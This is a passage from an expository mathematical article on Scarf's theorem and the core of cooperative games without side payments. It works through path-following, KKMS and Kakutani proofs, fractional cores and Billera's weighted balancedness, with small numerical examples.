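Until the algorithm stops, the feasible basis contains column {1}, the ordinal basis does not, and all the other columns of the feasible basis are also in the ordinal basis. Such a pair of bases is called a position. The algorithm can leave a position by changing either the feasible basis or the ordinal basis. Each change has only one possible result, because the small adjustments to b and C have removed all ties. Each change is also reversible, so after any step, one of the two changes would undo that step, and the algorithm makes the other.

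The only possible move from the starting position is to change the feasible basis. That basis consists of the single players, so changing the ordinal basis instead would require a second ordinal basis containing {2} and {3}, and none exists. The third column must be the pair with the largest entry in row 1, because otherwise that pair's entries would exceed u in every row.

The path cannot return to a room it has already visited. To do so for the first time, it would have to enter through a door it had not used before, but it has already used both doors of every room it has passed through and the only door of the starting room. Since there are finitely many rooms, the path must end. It can end only where a change makes the two bases coincide, either because {1} leaves the feasible basis, as it did here, or because {1} enters the ordinal basis.

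The same picture shows that the number of solutions is odd, as Aharoni and Fleiner observe for matrices without ties. Each path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One end is the starting position and all the others are solutions, so the number of solutions is odd and there is at least one.

Shapley traced this kind of path-following to the Lemke–Howson procedure, which finds equilibria in games between two players who act independently. The argument puts no useful limit on the length of the path. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues, 2009) showed that finding a core point of a balanced game is PPAD-complete, so it is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

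### From the lemma to the theorem

Let u be the utility vector at the end of a run. The weights of each player's coalitions sum to 1, so every player belongs to at least one coalition with a positive weight. A player's payoffs as a member are smaller than the numbers that fill the places of non-members, so $u_i$ is the lowest payoff that player i gets in any of her coalitions in the final basis. Each coalition in the basis can therefore give all its members at least what u gives them. Payoff sets are comprehensive, so u is feasible for each of these coalitions. The coalitions with positive weights form a balanced collection.

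No coalition can block u with a payoff vector on its list, either. By the lemma, some row i of that vector's column has an entry no larger than $u_i$. Because $u_i$ is an actual payoff, it is smaller than every number that stands for a non-member, so player i must belong to the coalition. She would gain nothing by joining in blocking u. In the pairing game, this player is 2 in the pair {1,2}, 3 in {2,3} and 1 in {3,1}. Each would get 1 from the pair and already gets 1 under u.

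The argument assigns each player the payoff from the worst of her coalitions. Danilov and Karzanov (2022), in *Stable and meta-stable contract networks*, apply the same comparison to people who can sign several contracts at once. Roughly, a set of contracts is meta-stable if no contract would be better for every one of its parties than the worst contract she already has. Meta-stable sets always exist, but people may want to drop some of the contracts in them. In the pairing game, the set of all three pair contracts is meta-stable, although each player would rather keep only the contract with her favourite partner.

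The algorithm needs finite lists, but most payoff sets contain infinitely many vectors, so Scarf used approximations. We take a finite list of payoff vectors from each V(S), run the algorithm, and repeat with longer lists that leave ever smaller gaps. Each run produces an unblocked vector and a balanced collection. There are only finitely many collections of coalitions, so at least one appears in infinitely many runs, and we can keep just those runs.

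The vectors from these runs are bounded, since nobody gets less than she could get alone and payoff sets do not allow unlimited gains above that level, so some sequence of them approaches a limit. The limit is feasible for every coalition in the recurring collection because payoff sets are closed. If some coalition could give all its members strictly more than the limit, a fine enough list would contain a vector that also gave them strictly more than the later vectors in the sequence. The lemma rules that out, so no coalition blocks the limit.

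For example, suppose any two of three players can divide one unit, and we list only divisions into thirds. The vector (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is feasible for every pair, and no pair can block it with a listed division, because one partner always gets ⅓ or less. With ninths, the same reasoning gives each player 4/9, and with ninety-ninths it gives 49/99. A split of ½ each would block all of these vectors, but none of the lists includes it. As the lists get finer, the vectors approach (½, ½, ½), which no pair can block.

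The limit argument completes the hard step of the proof, that every NTU game has a nonempty fractional core. Only the easy step uses balancedness, which makes a vector in the fractional core feasible for the grand coalition.

The proof resembles Bondareva's duality proof for TU games. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026) makes the connection explicit by deriving Scarf's theorem from a nonlinear counterpart of duality. That derivation also uses balancedness only once, as the inclusion that the general result requires.

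### The fractional core

Scarf did not name the vectors that his argument finds in unbalanced games. Bludov and Musin (2025), in *On Scarf's Theorem for Cooperative Games with Externalities*, know of only two earlier treatments of the fractional core in NTU games, by Danilov and by Biró and Fleiner. Bludov and Musin compare the fractional core to a mixed strategy, in which a player with no stable single choice divides her probability among several.

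Biró and Fleiner interpret the weights as intensities, much as Danilov interprets them as lengths of time. The solution is stable because every activity below full intensity has at least one member who does not want more of it, since she has filled her time with activities she likes at least as much. In the pairing game, player 2 splits her time equally between players 1 and 3. She will not give player 1 more time, because she would have to take it from player 3, whom she prefers.

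In one of Biró and Fleiner's examples, players A, B, C and D can play bridge, and C, D and E can play poker. C prefers poker and D prefers bridge. Playing bridge two thirds of the time and poker one third is a fractional solution, because C does not want more bridge and D does not want more poker. Playing only bridge is also stable, as is playing only poker. Finding a fractional solution therefore does not show that the core is empty.

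If every weight is 0 or 1, the coalitions with weight 1 partition the players, so they can all operate at once. The outcome is then in the core even if the game is not balanced, provided that the grand coalition can let its parts work separately.

When only pairs can work together, the weights can always be chosen from 0, ½ and 1. Aharoni and Fleiner derive this from Scarf's lemma, though Jimmy Tan had proved it earlier by another method. The pairs with weight ½ form cycles like the one in the pairing game. If a cycle has even length, we can keep every second pair and discard the others. Suppose four players sit in a ring, can work only with their neighbours, and all prefer the neighbour on the right. The pairs {1,2} and {3,4} are stable, because players 1 and 3 have their favourite partners and every other pair includes one of them. We can't alternate pairs this way in a cycle of three,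 and Tan showed that if the solution contains an odd cycle, no stable pairing exists. Removing one of the three pairs would break the cycle.

Odd cycles also cannot occur when the players come in two groups and every pair takes one member from each, as in matching doctors with hospitals that have one post each. The weights can then be whole numbers, and the algorithm finds a stable matching. Faenza and colleagues showed that with suitable pivots the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of people. They also found that, under the usual way of filling in C, every matching the lemma can produce gives at least one person the best partner she has in any stable matching. The lemma therefore cannot produce compromises in which nobody gets her best stable partner, even though in some markets nearly all the stable matchings are of this kind. This makes the algorithm a poor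 way to choose a fair point in the core, though it is still a good way to show that the core is not empty.

Larger coalitions can require intensities smaller than ½. Biró and Fleiner start with a cycle among players A, B and C in which each pair also needs one of three helpers, D, E and F. Each trio runs at an intensity of ½, which leaves each helper with half her time free. The helpers' preferences for one another also form a cycle, and each pair of helpers runs at ¼. Adding more layers of helpers can make the intensities as small as we like.

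Bludov and Musin show that even the fractional core can be empty if a coalition can pass what it earns to players outside it.

### Taking turns

Weights of ½ can sometimes serve as a timetable. In an example from Bludov and Musin, three companies have to clean up pollution. Working alone, companies 1, 2 and 3 would pay 10, 15 and 20. Companies 1 and 2 can do their combined work for 22, companies 1 and 3 for 28, and companies 2 and 3 for 32. All three working together would pay 100. Suppose that each company does half of its clean-up with one partner and half with the other, and that half the work costs half as much. The total is then 11 + 14 + 16 = 41, compared with 42 for the best arrangement of full-time coalitions. The companies can divide the 41 as 9, 13 and 19, and no pair can do better, because each pair's shares add up to exactly what the pair would pay by itself.

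This works because different halves of a clean-up can go to different partners, whatever the others are doing at the time. In the pairing game, partners have to work at the same time. Any two pairs have a player in common, so only one pair can work at a time, and three pairs working half a day each would need a day and a half. The balancing weights ensure that each player has enough time in total, but not that partners are free at the same moments. If all three pairs could fit their half-days into one day, each player would get 2 for half the day and 1 for the other half, an average of 1.5.

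Scarf's condition asks only whether the grand coalition can give each player 1, and it can do that by rotating. Let each pair work for a third of the time while the remaining player waits:

| Period | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} works | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| {2,3} works | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| {3,1} works | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A lottery that chooses each pair with probability ⅓ gives the same expected payoffs. If the grand coalition can use either method, (1, 1, 1) belongs to V(N) and the game is balanced. The vector is then in the core, because no coalition can give all its members more than 1. A player alone gets 0, every pair includes a member who would get only 1, and the grand coalition's payoffs never add up to more than 3.

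The point (1, 1, 1) is also the only one in the core. Suppose player 1 gets less than 1. Players 3 and 1 can block the outcome unless player 3 already gets 2, which is possible only if {3,1} works all the time. Player 2 then gets nothing, so players 1 and 2 can block instead. By symmetry, every player must get at least 1, and since the total is 3, each gets exactly 1.

The agreement has to bind the players for the whole rotation. While {1,2} is working, players 2 and 3 would both gain by forming their own pair immediately, and some pair has the same incentive in every period. After a lottery, the two players who like the result least have the same reason to abandon it. The core compares average or expected payoffs, so it does not cover a coalition that waits for its turn and then leaves.

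Rotation also only just works here. Suppose the favoured partner in each pair gets 1.9 instead of 2. The algorithm would take the same path and end at (1, 1, 1) again, because the pivots depend only on the order of the entries in each row. But the average payoff from an equal rotation depends on their sizes, and it falls to 2.9/3, or about 0.97. Every player would still need at least 1 to prevent blocking, and the total available is only 2.9, so the core is empty even with rotation.

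## A triangle covered by coalitions: the proof by the KKMS theorem and fixed points

Shapley's proof of Scarf's theorem, published in 1973, also follows a path to an unblocked payoff vector, but it needs no matrices. For three players, the path runs through a triangle cut into small pieces. Each corner of a piece is labeled with a coalition, and the path leads to a piece whose coalitions form a balanced collection. With more players, the triangle becomes a simplex, such as a tetrahedron for four players.

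### Sperner's lemma and the KKM theorem

Sperner's lemma (1928) concerns a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3, cut into smaller triangles that meet edge to edge. We label every vertex of the small triangles with 1, 2 or 3. Each corner of the large triangle keeps its own number. A vertex on one of the sides takes the number at either end of that side, and a vertex in the interior can take any number. However we choose the labels within these rules, at least one small triangle has all three labels.

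We can see why by treating the small triangles as rooms and every edge whose ends are labelled 1 and 2 as a door. A room with all three labels has exactly one door, and any other room has two doors or none. Doors to the outside can occur only on the side between corners 1 and 2, since each of the other sides lacks one of these labels. Along that side the labels start at 1 and end at 2, so they change an odd number of times. Each change is a door, so the number of outside doors is odd.

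A walker enters through an outside door and leaves each room by its other door. The walk ends either back outside or in a room with only one door, which has all three labels. Each walk that ends outside uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one walk ends in such a room.

The theorem of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz (KKM) is a version of Sperner's lemma for sets. Suppose three closed sets $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ cover the triangle, each corner $i$ lies in $C_i$, and the side joining corners $i$ and $j$ is covered by $C_i$ and $C_j$. Then the three sets have a point in common. To prove this, cut the triangle into small pieces and label each vertex with the number of a set that contains it, following Sperner's rule. Some piece has all three labels, so it touches all three sets. As the pieces get smaller, a sequence of such pieces closes in on a single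 point, which belongs to all three sets because they are closed.

### Labels that are coalitions

Shapley's labels are coalitions instead of single numbers. Corner 1 must have the label {1}. A vertex on the side between corners 1 and 2 can have {1}, {2} or {1,2}, and a vertex in the interior can have any coalition. Shapley concludes instead that at least one small triangle has labels that form a balanced collection.

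The proof depends on a geometric description of balanced collections. Let $m_S$ be the centre of the face that coalition S spans. For three players, $m_{\{1\}} = (1,0,0)$ is a corner, $m_{\{1,2\}} = (½,½,0)$ is the midpoint of a side and $m_N = (⅓,⅓,⅓)$ is the centre of the triangle. A collection is balanced exactly when $m_N$ lies in the convex hull of its coalitions' centres, the smallest convex region that contains them. The balancing weights give the position:

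$$m_N = \sum_S \frac{\lambda_S |S|}{n}\, m_S.$$

The coefficients sum to 1 because $\sum_S \lambda_S |S|$ adds up the time of all n players, and each has one unit.

The midpoints of the three sides surround the centre of the triangle, so the three pairs are balanced. The centre also lies on the segment from corner 3 to the midpoint of the opposite side, so {1,2} and {3} are balanced. But {1,2} and {1,3} are not balanced, because player 1's coordinate is ½ everywhere on the segment between their midpoints and ⅓ at the centre. This is the geometric version of the earlier observation that players 2 and 3 would each need all of player 1's time.

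When the labels are coalitions, an edge is a door if the segment between the centres of its two labels crosses the line from the midpoint of side 1–2 to the centre of the triangle. If every label is a single player, the doors are the same as before.

Joining the midpoints of the three sides cuts the triangle into four smaller ones. Suppose the midpoint of side 1–2 is labelled {1}, that of side 2–3 is labelled {2,3} and that of side 1–3 is labelled {1,3}. The middle triangle then has the labels {1}, {2,3} and {1,3}, and the one at corner 2 has {1}, {2} and {2,3}. Both are balanced because they share the edge with labels {1} and {2,3}, which is balanced by itself. The number of balanced triangles is therefore even in this example, so we can't prove that one always exists by showing that their number is always odd.

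Shapley avoids such ties by moving the coalitions' centres slightly. If we move the centre for {2,3} a little towards corner 2, the shared edge is no longer balanced, and only the middle triangle surrounds $m_N$. The single outside door is the half of side 1–2 next to corner 2. It leads into the small triangle at corner 2, and the door with labels {1} and {2,3} leads from there into the middle one, where the walk ends. In higher dimensions, Shapley finds the outside doors by applying the same method to a face with one player fewer, beginning at a corner. (The moved centres correspond to Billera's π weights.)

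Taking smaller and smaller pieces gives the KKMS theorem, where the S stands for Shapley. Suppose a simplex Δ has a closed set $C_S$ for each coalition S, and these sets satisfy the boundary condition

$$\Delta^T \subseteq \bigcup_{S \subseteq T} C_S \quad \text{for every coalition } T,$$

where $\Delta^T$ is the face spanned by the members of T. In other words, coalitions made up only of members of T must cover T's face. Then there is a balanced collection whose sets have a point in common. As *Using the KKM theorem* (2024) notes, the sets of a KKMS cover need not all meet, unlike those of a KKM cover.

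### From the cover to the core

To apply the theorem to a game, Shapley sets the payoff each player can get alone to 0. He then picks a number M larger than any payoff a coalition can give one of its members while giving all of them at least 0. The simplex has one corner on each player's axis, at −nM, far below the payoffs that matter. From each point of the simplex, we raise all the players' payoffs at the same rate until we reach the outer boundary of the union of the payoff sets. The starting point belongs to $C_S$ if S can achieve the payoff vector we reach.

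In the pairing game, where each pair gives 2 to one partner and 1 to the other, we can take M = 3. The corners are then (−9, 0, 0), (0, −9, 0) and (0, 0, −9).

| Starting point | Payoffs reached | Coalitions that can achieve them |
|---|---|---|
| Corner 1: (−9, 0, 0) | (0, 9, 9) | {1} |
| On side 1–2: (−5, −4, 0) | (0, 1, 5) | {1} and {1,2} |
| Midpoint of side 1–2: (−4.5, −4.5, 0) | (1, 1, 5.5) | {1,2} |
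| Centre: (−3, −3, −3) | (1, 1, 1) | {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,1} |

Players 2 and 3 can receive 9 in the top row only because player 1's payoff set places no limit on the other players' payoffs. The sets for the three pairs meet at the centre, which leads to the vector that Scarf's algorithm found.

The boundary condition holds in general for a similar reason. Take a point on the face of a coalition T that leaves somebody out. Its coordinates for the members of T sum to −nM, and T has fewer than n members, so at least one of them starts below −M. That member can get 0 alone, so everyone's payoff must rise by more than M to reach the outer boundary. Players outside T start at 0, so they end with more than M. Nobody gets less than 0 on the outer boundary, since the point would then lie strictly inside that player's own payoff set. But M is more than a coalition can give any member while giving the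 others at least 0. So only coalitions within T can achieve these payoffs, as the theorem requires.

The KKMS theorem now gives a point that lies in all the sets corresponding to a balanced collection of coalitions. Each of these coalitions can achieve the payoff vector reached from that point. No coalition can block this vector, because it is on the outer boundary of the union. The vector is therefore in the fractional core, and if the game is balanced, it is in the core.

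A starting point leads to a core outcome if and only if the grand coalition is one of its labels. The pairing game with only one pair working at a time has no core outcome, so its $C_N$ is empty. Balancedness means that any point shared by all the sets of a balanced collection also lies in $C_N$.

### A proof from Kakutani's theorem

Shapley and Vohra (1991), in *On Kakutani's fixed point theorem, the K-K-M-S theorem and the core*, prove Scarf's theorem without cutting up a simplex. They use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which economists also use to show that markets have equilibrium prices. Kakutani's theorem applies to a rule that assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a nonempty convex subset of that set. The rule must also be closed, meaning that if a sequence of points approaches a limit, and points chosen from their assigned sets also approach a limit, the second limit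 belongs to the set assigned to the first. Under these conditions, some point belongs to its own assigned set.

The proof uses rays from the origin, so each player's payoff from working alone must be positive. We can arrange this by adding a constant to everybody's payoffs, which does not change who can block what. In the pairing game we add 1, so each pair gives 3 to one partner and 2 to the other, and a single player gets 1.

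**The ray map.** A point x of the ordinary simplex is a list of nonnegative shares that sum to 1. Let W be the union of all the payoff sets, cut off at a ceiling q. We choose q to be higher than any payoff a coalition can give one member while giving every member at least 0. We follow the ray from the origin through x until it leaves W, and call the last point f(x). In the pairing game we can take q = 5. The ray through the centre leaves W at (2, 2, 2), which all three pairs can achieve. Subtracting the 1 we added earlier gives (1, 1, 1).

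Because of the ceiling, if f(x) gives some player 0, it gives another player exactly q. The proof needs this property later. It holds because the player with 0 could get more alone, so her own payoff set would allow everybody's payoffs to rise a little unless one of them had already reached the ceiling. For example, the ray to corner 1 ends at (5, 0, 0). Players 2 and 3 can achieve this vector, alone or together, because it gives them nothing. Corner 1 therefore has only labels that leave out player 1, the opposite of what Shapley's boundary condition requires. Shapley and Vohra go directly to a fixed point instead of applying the KKMS theorem here.

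**The coalition centres.** Let G(x) be the set of centres $m_S$ of all the coalitions that can achieve f(x), and let g be any point in its convex hull. These coalitions form a balanced collection if the hull contains $m_N$, whose coordinates are all 1/n. If $g_i$ is above 1/n, player i appears too often under the weights that produce g.

**The adjustment map.** The next step raises the shares of players who appear too often and rescales the shares so that they still sum to 1:

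$$h_i(x,g)=\frac{x_i+\max(g_i-1/n,\,0)}{1+\sum_j \max(g_j-1/n,\,0)}.$$

This resembles raising the price of a good when demand exceeds supply, and Shapley and Vohra note that similar maps are familiar from market equilibrium theory. Suppose the shares in the pairing game are (½, ¼, ¼). The ray reaches (4, 2, 2), which only the pair {2,3} can achieve, so g = (0, ½, ½). The adjustment changes the shares to (0.375, 0.3125, 0.3125). The new ray reaches (2.4, 2, 2), which both {1,2} and {2,3} can achieve. Player 2 belongs to both pairs, so the next adjustment would raise her share.

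**The fixed point.** Kakutani's theorem applies to x and g together. It gives a pair (x, g) such that g is in the convex hull of G(x) and the adjustment leaves x unchanged. The second condition is equivalent to

$$x_i \sum_j \max(g_j-1/n,\,0)=\max(g_i-1/n,\,0)\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

Suppose g were not $m_N$. Its coordinates sum to 1, so at least one would exceed 1/n and the sum on the left would be positive. Every player with a positive share would then have $g_i$ above 1/n. Not all the players could have positive shares, because the coordinates of g would then sum to more than 1.

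In the other case, some player has a share of 0. Each player with a positive share has a positive $g_i$, so she belongs to a coalition that can achieve f(x), and her payoff is below q. The remaining players get 0. So some player gets 0 and none gets q, which contradicts the property of f established above. Hence g equals $m_N$, and the coalitions that can achieve f(x) form a balanced collection.

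Every payoff is below q, so the ceiling does not exclude any improvement. If a coalition could block f(x), then f(x) would lie strictly inside W. Since f(x) is not strictly inside W, it is in the fractional core.

Shapley and Vohra also prove the KKMS theorem in this way. They move each point x to $x + m_N - g$, where g is in the convex hull of the centres of x's labels. A fixed point must have balanced labels. Because some points can leave the simplex, they extend the labels to a larger simplex. They then show that a fixed point cannot lie in the added region, since a player with a negative coordinate there would need a coordinate of 1/n.

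Other proofs need only Brouwer's theorem, which concerns continuous functions that map each point to a single point. Krasa and Yannelis (1994) gave a short one in *An elementary proof of the Knaster-Kuratowski-Mazurkiewicz-Shapley Theorem*. Herings (1997), in *An extremely simple proof of the K-K-M-S Theorem*, gave an explicit function whose fixed points correspond to the points where a balanced collection of sets meets, together with the balancing weights.

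### What the proofs construct

All these arguments lead to a vector in the fractional core, but they approximate different things. Scarf solves a game with finite lists of options exactly, and needs a limit only to extend the result to the full payoff sets.

Shapley keeps the payoff sets whole and divides the simplex instead. His path leads to a small piece whose vertices have balanced labels, but the vertices are different points, so each coalition achieves a slightly different payoff vector. These vectors coincide only in the limit. To get small pieces, he divides each cell into n! parts and repeats this as needed. For three players, ten rounds produce about 60 million triangles, each less than 2% as wide as the original. The path usually passes through only some of them, and a computer can work out each triangle's neighbour as it follows the path.

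The path finds one solution but may miss others. Shapley shows that different orderings of the players can lead to different solutions. But if vertices that all have the same label surround a balanced piece, that ring has no doors, so no path from outside can reach the piece. Finding every solution can therefore require searching the whole simplex.

The proof from Kakutani's theorem is the shortest of the three and uses no approximations of its own, but it gives no method for finding the fixed point, and repeating the adjustment may not reach it. The proof still relies on a limit indirectly, because a standard proof of Kakutani's theorem starts from Sperner's lemma and goes through the KKM and Brouwer theorems. *A Path Following Procedure for Finding a Point in the Core* also avoids replacing the payoff sets with lists, by following a finite sequence of possibly curved paths through the original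 sets.

### Other shapes and other boundaries

*A Simple Proof of K-K-M-S Theorem* (Komiya, 1994) extends the theorem from simplices to polytopes, shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. Each face has a closed set and a chosen point, which need not be its centre. If the sets of each face and its subfaces together cover that face, then some of the sets share a point, and the chosen point of the whole polytope is a weighted average of the chosen points of those sets' faces.

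For example, suppose four closed sets, one for each corner, cover a square, and the sets of each side's two corners cover that side. If the centre is the chosen point, Komiya's theorem implies that the sets of some pair of opposite corners share a point, because a group of corners surrounds the centre only if it contains two opposite ones.

Frick and Zerbib (2017), in *Colorful coverings of polytopes and piercing numbers of colorful d-intervals*, prove Komiya's theorem in a few lines. They cut the polytope into small simplices, label each vertex with a face, and send the vertex to that face's chosen point. Extending this linearly over each simplex gives a continuous map from the polytope to itself. The labelling rule ensures that the map sends each face into itself, so on the boundary it can be gradually deformed to the identity without passing through the interior. Such a map must cover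 the whole polytope, so it sends some point to the polytope's own chosen point, and the labels of the simplex containing that point are balanced. Passing from labels to sets again requires a limit, and Frick and Zerbib say their method therefore has no immediate use as an algorithm.

They also prove a version with several covers at once. In the simplest case, due to Gale, three people each paint a triangle red, white and blue according to the KKM rules. Some point is then red for one person, white for another and blue for the third. Francis Su used related ideas to show that housemates can divide the rent so that each of them prefers a different room. Musin's *KKM type theorems with boundary conditions* (2015) derives Su's result from a generalization of Gale's.

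Musin mainly changes the boundary condition. As a point moves once around the edge of a triangle, we can follow a weighted average of the centres of the point's labels, with weights that vary continuously. Under the KKMS condition, this average goes around the centre of the triangle once. The number of turns, counted with direction, is called the degree. If no balanced collection of sets had a common point in the triangle, the average would never equal the centre. We could then shrink the loop around the edge to a point without the average passing through the centre, which is possible only if the degree is 0. So if the degree is not 0, some balanced collection has a common point.

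With labels 1, 2 and 3, the degree is the number of steps from 1 to 2 around the boundary minus the number of steps from 2 to 1. Musin's example has the boundary labels 1221231232112231231. It has five steps from 1 to 2 and two from 2 to 1, so the degree is 3, and every labelling of the interior produces at least three triangles with all three labels.

Bludov (2025) proved the converse in *Balanced Sets and Homotopy Invariants of Covers*. If the cover of the boundary has degree 0 and no balanced collection meets on the boundary, one can extend the cover to the interior so that none meets there either. So when no balanced collection meets on the boundary, the degree alone determines whether one must meet in the interior. Shapley's condition conveniently guarantees a degree of 1.

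The degree also limits the number of solutions. Bludov and Musin show that the points where balanced collections meet correspond one to one with the vectors in the fractional core. If these points form separate pieces, each piece has an index, which is the degree measured on a small boundary around it, and the indices sum to the degree at the outer boundary. One of their examples has indices of 2 and −1, for a total of 1. The total is always 1 or −1 in an ordinary NTU game, though threats can change it. If every piece in an ordinary game has index 1 or −1, the number of pieces must therefore be odd, like the number of solutions in Scarf's lemma.

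*Covering and labeling generalizations of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem* (2025) develops a parallel theory from the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which concerns opposite points on a sphere. Its main result is related to Komiya's theorem in the same way that the Borsuk–Ulam theorem is related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

### Linear programming and Scarf's theorem from one cover

Bludov's November 2026 paper, *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems*, derives both linear programming duality and Scarf's theorem from one covering argument.

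In a linear program that minimises a total cost, each constraint requires a weighted sum of the variables to reach a given level. Suppose there is a direction in which all these sums increase. From any starting point, we can move forwards or backwards along that direction to the first point at which every constraint holds, and label the starting point with the constraints that hold there with equality. The starting points that share a given label form a set, and these sets cover the whole space. Far from the origin, the slopes of the constraints determine which labels appear, and this gives the cover a nonzero degree. It follows that at some point the constraints that hold with equality can be combined, with nonnegative weights, to give exactly the cost function. These weights solve the dual problem, and the cost at that point equals the dual value, as the duality theorem states.

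The argument still works if the required levels vary across the triangle, provided they do not rise too fast. Some of them may fall at any rate. The argument therefore covers NTU games, because we can describe each payoff set by a limit on the members' total payoff that depends on how they divide it. In the original pairing game, players 1 and 2 can have a total of 3 if player 1 gets exactly 1 more than player 2, and the limit falls by 1 for each unit the difference moves away from 1. At (1, 1, 1) the difference is 0, so the limit is 2, which is what the two players get. The other pairs also get exactly their limits, and giving each of the three pairs a weight of ½ counts each player once.

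In general, the constraints that hold with equality belong to the coalitions that can achieve the payoff vector. By the theorem, these coalitions form a balanced collection, so the vector is in the fractional core.

In linear programming duality, the weights also guarantee that no other solution has a smaller total, but this guarantee does not carry over here. For example, if the favoured partner in each pair gets 1.9 instead of 2, the covering argument still leads to (1, 1, 1), with a total of 3, but (0, 1, 1.9) is also unblocked and its total is only 2.9.

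## Billera's game with a core but no balance: weaker versions of the condition

Scarf's condition guarantees a core outcome, but some games have one without meeting the condition, including the opening example with three laboratories. Later work weakened the condition in stages, until it covered every game with a core. The first stage changes only how we count the players' time. With ordinary balancing weights, an hour of a coalition's work takes an hour from each member, but the proofs do not require this.

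Suppose three players can together reach any payoffs that add up to at most 3. On their own, players 1 and 2 can reach any payoffs with $2x_1 + x_2 \le 4$, so player 2 gains two units for every unit player 1 gives up. Every other coalition can give its members at most 0 each.

The collection {1,2}, {3} is balanced, and (0, 4, 0) is feasible for both of its coalitions. The grand coalition cannot achieve a total of 4, so the game is not balanced. But (2, 0, 1) is in the core. Its total is 3, and players 1 and 2 are at the limit of what they can achieve as a pair, since 2 × 2 + 0 = 4. No other coalition can give anyone more than 0. The whole core is the triangle with corners (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 0).

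Changing the units would not help, because Scarf's condition depends only on the order of each player's payoffs. If we counted player 2's payoffs in units twice as large, the pair could exchange payoffs one for one, but the grand coalition no longer could.

### Players who count unequally

Suppose instead that the pair {1,2} takes two hours of player 1's time for every hour of player 2's. If each player has the same amount of time, player 2 still has half of hers when player 1 runs out, so the players can no longer use up all their time on {1,2} and {3}. Player 2 needs another coalition, and every other coalition except N gives her at most 0, which rules out (0, 4, 0).

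In general, we choose for each coalition S a list of weights $\pi_S$, one for each player. The weights are nonnegative, sum to 1, and are 0 for players outside S. For the grand coalition we can take equal weights of 1/n. A collection is π-balanced if there are nonnegative numbers $\mu_S$, one for each coalition in it, such that

$$\sum_S \mu_S\, \pi_S = \pi_N.$$

A game is π-balanced if any payoff vector feasible for every coalition in a π-balanced collection is also feasible for the grand coalition. If the members of each coalition have equal weights, this is Scarf's condition, and the numbers $\mu_S$ are the balancing weights on a different scale. Billera found in his doctoral dissertation, *On Cores and Bargaining Sets for n-Person Cooperative Games without Side Payments* (1968), that a game has a nonempty core if it is π-balanced for at least one choice of π.

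The illustrative game is π-balanced if players 1 and 2 have weights of ⅔ and ⅓ in their pair and every other coalition weights its members equally. To check this, take a π-balanced collection and a payoff vector $x$ that is feasible for every coalition in it. If the collection contains N, $x$ is already feasible for N. Otherwise, player 3 must belong to a smaller coalition, so $x_3 \le 0$. If the collection contains {1,2}, player 2 must also belong to {2} or {2,3}, because the pair gives player 2 less weight than player 1. So $x_2 \le 0$, and since the pair's limit is $x_1 \le 2 - x_2/2$, the total is at most 2. If the collection does not contain {1,2}, nobody gets more than 0. In both cases the grand coalition can achieve $x$.

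The same weights work for the three laboratories. Their game fails Scarf's balance condition because (3, 3, 1) is feasible for {1,2} and {3} but is not at or below either P = (4, 2, 3) or R = (2, 2, 6). If the pair takes twice as much of laboratory 1's time, laboratory 2 must also belong to a coalition that gives it at most 1. The best vector that remains is (3, 1, 1), which is below P. Reversing the weights would leave (1, 3, 1), which is not at or below P or R because both give laboratory 2 only 2.

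We may try any weights π, and only one choice has to work. The weights need not describe how anyone actually spends her time, but in some models they do have a direct meaning. Bludov and Musin note that Biró and Fleiner's activities can require different contributions from different participants.

Billera's own example gives the players different amounts of time. Each pair has one option, and a player alone gets 0:

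| Coalition | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 4 | 3 | – |
| {2,3} | – | 4 | 3 |
| {1,3} | 2 | – | 5 |
| {1,2,3}, first option | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| {1,2,3}, second option | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The vector (2, 0, 5) is feasible for {1,3} and {2} but not for all three players, so Scarf's condition fails. Billera gives player 1 one hour, player 2 two hours and player 3 three hours, and lets every pair use equal time from both members. Player 3 can now avoid time alone only by spending one hour with player 1 and two with player 2. Any vector feasible for both of those pairs is at or below the second option. If player 3 spends time alone, she gets at most 0, so a vector could exceed both options only if player 1 got more than 2 and player 2 more than 3. But player 1 can get more than 2 only by pairing with player 2, and in that pair player 2 gets at most 3. The game is therefore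 balanced under these weights, and its core contains (2, 4, 3).

If we measure each player's time as a fraction of her own total, the grand coalition's weights are equal again. An hour of {1,3} then takes all of player 1's time and a third of player 3's, so their weights in that pair are ¾ and ¼.

### Why the proofs carry over

Billera used Scarf's lemma with different numbers in A and b. In the matrix A, which recorded membership with ones and zeros, he replaced the ones in each coalition's column with its members' weights, and he replaced b with the weights of the grand coalition. The payoff matrix C stays the same, so ordinal pivots, which use only C, work as before. Cardinal pivots do the same arithmetic with the new numbers. Every player has a positive weight in the grand coalition, so when the pivoting ends she belongs to at least one coalition with a positive $\mu_S$. The lowest payoff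 she gets in those coalitions is therefore an actual payoff, as the argument requires.

In the geometric proofs, the list $\pi_S$ is a point on the face of the simplex that S spans, and it replaces the face's centre. Shapley and Vohra observe that their proof from Kakutani's theorem works wherever inside its face this point lies. The proof requires only that if an average of these points has a positive coordinate for some player, she belongs to at least one of the coalitions averaged. This is true because any point on the face of S has coordinate 0 for players outside S.

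In the illustrative game, the point for {1,2} moves from (½, ½, 0) to (⅔, ⅓, 0). The segment from there to corner 3 misses the centre of the triangle, since player 1's coordinate is twice player 2's all along it until both reach 0. Adding corner 2 gives a triangle that does contain the centre:

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,0\right)+\tfrac16\,(0,1,0)+\tfrac13\,(0,0,1)=\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right).$$

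So for any π, every game has an unblocked vector that is feasible for all the coalitions in some π-balanced collection. In Billera's game, with equal weights, this vector could be (0, 4, 0), which the grand coalition cannot achieve, but with weights of ⅔ and ⅓ it must be in the core.

### When the right weights always exist

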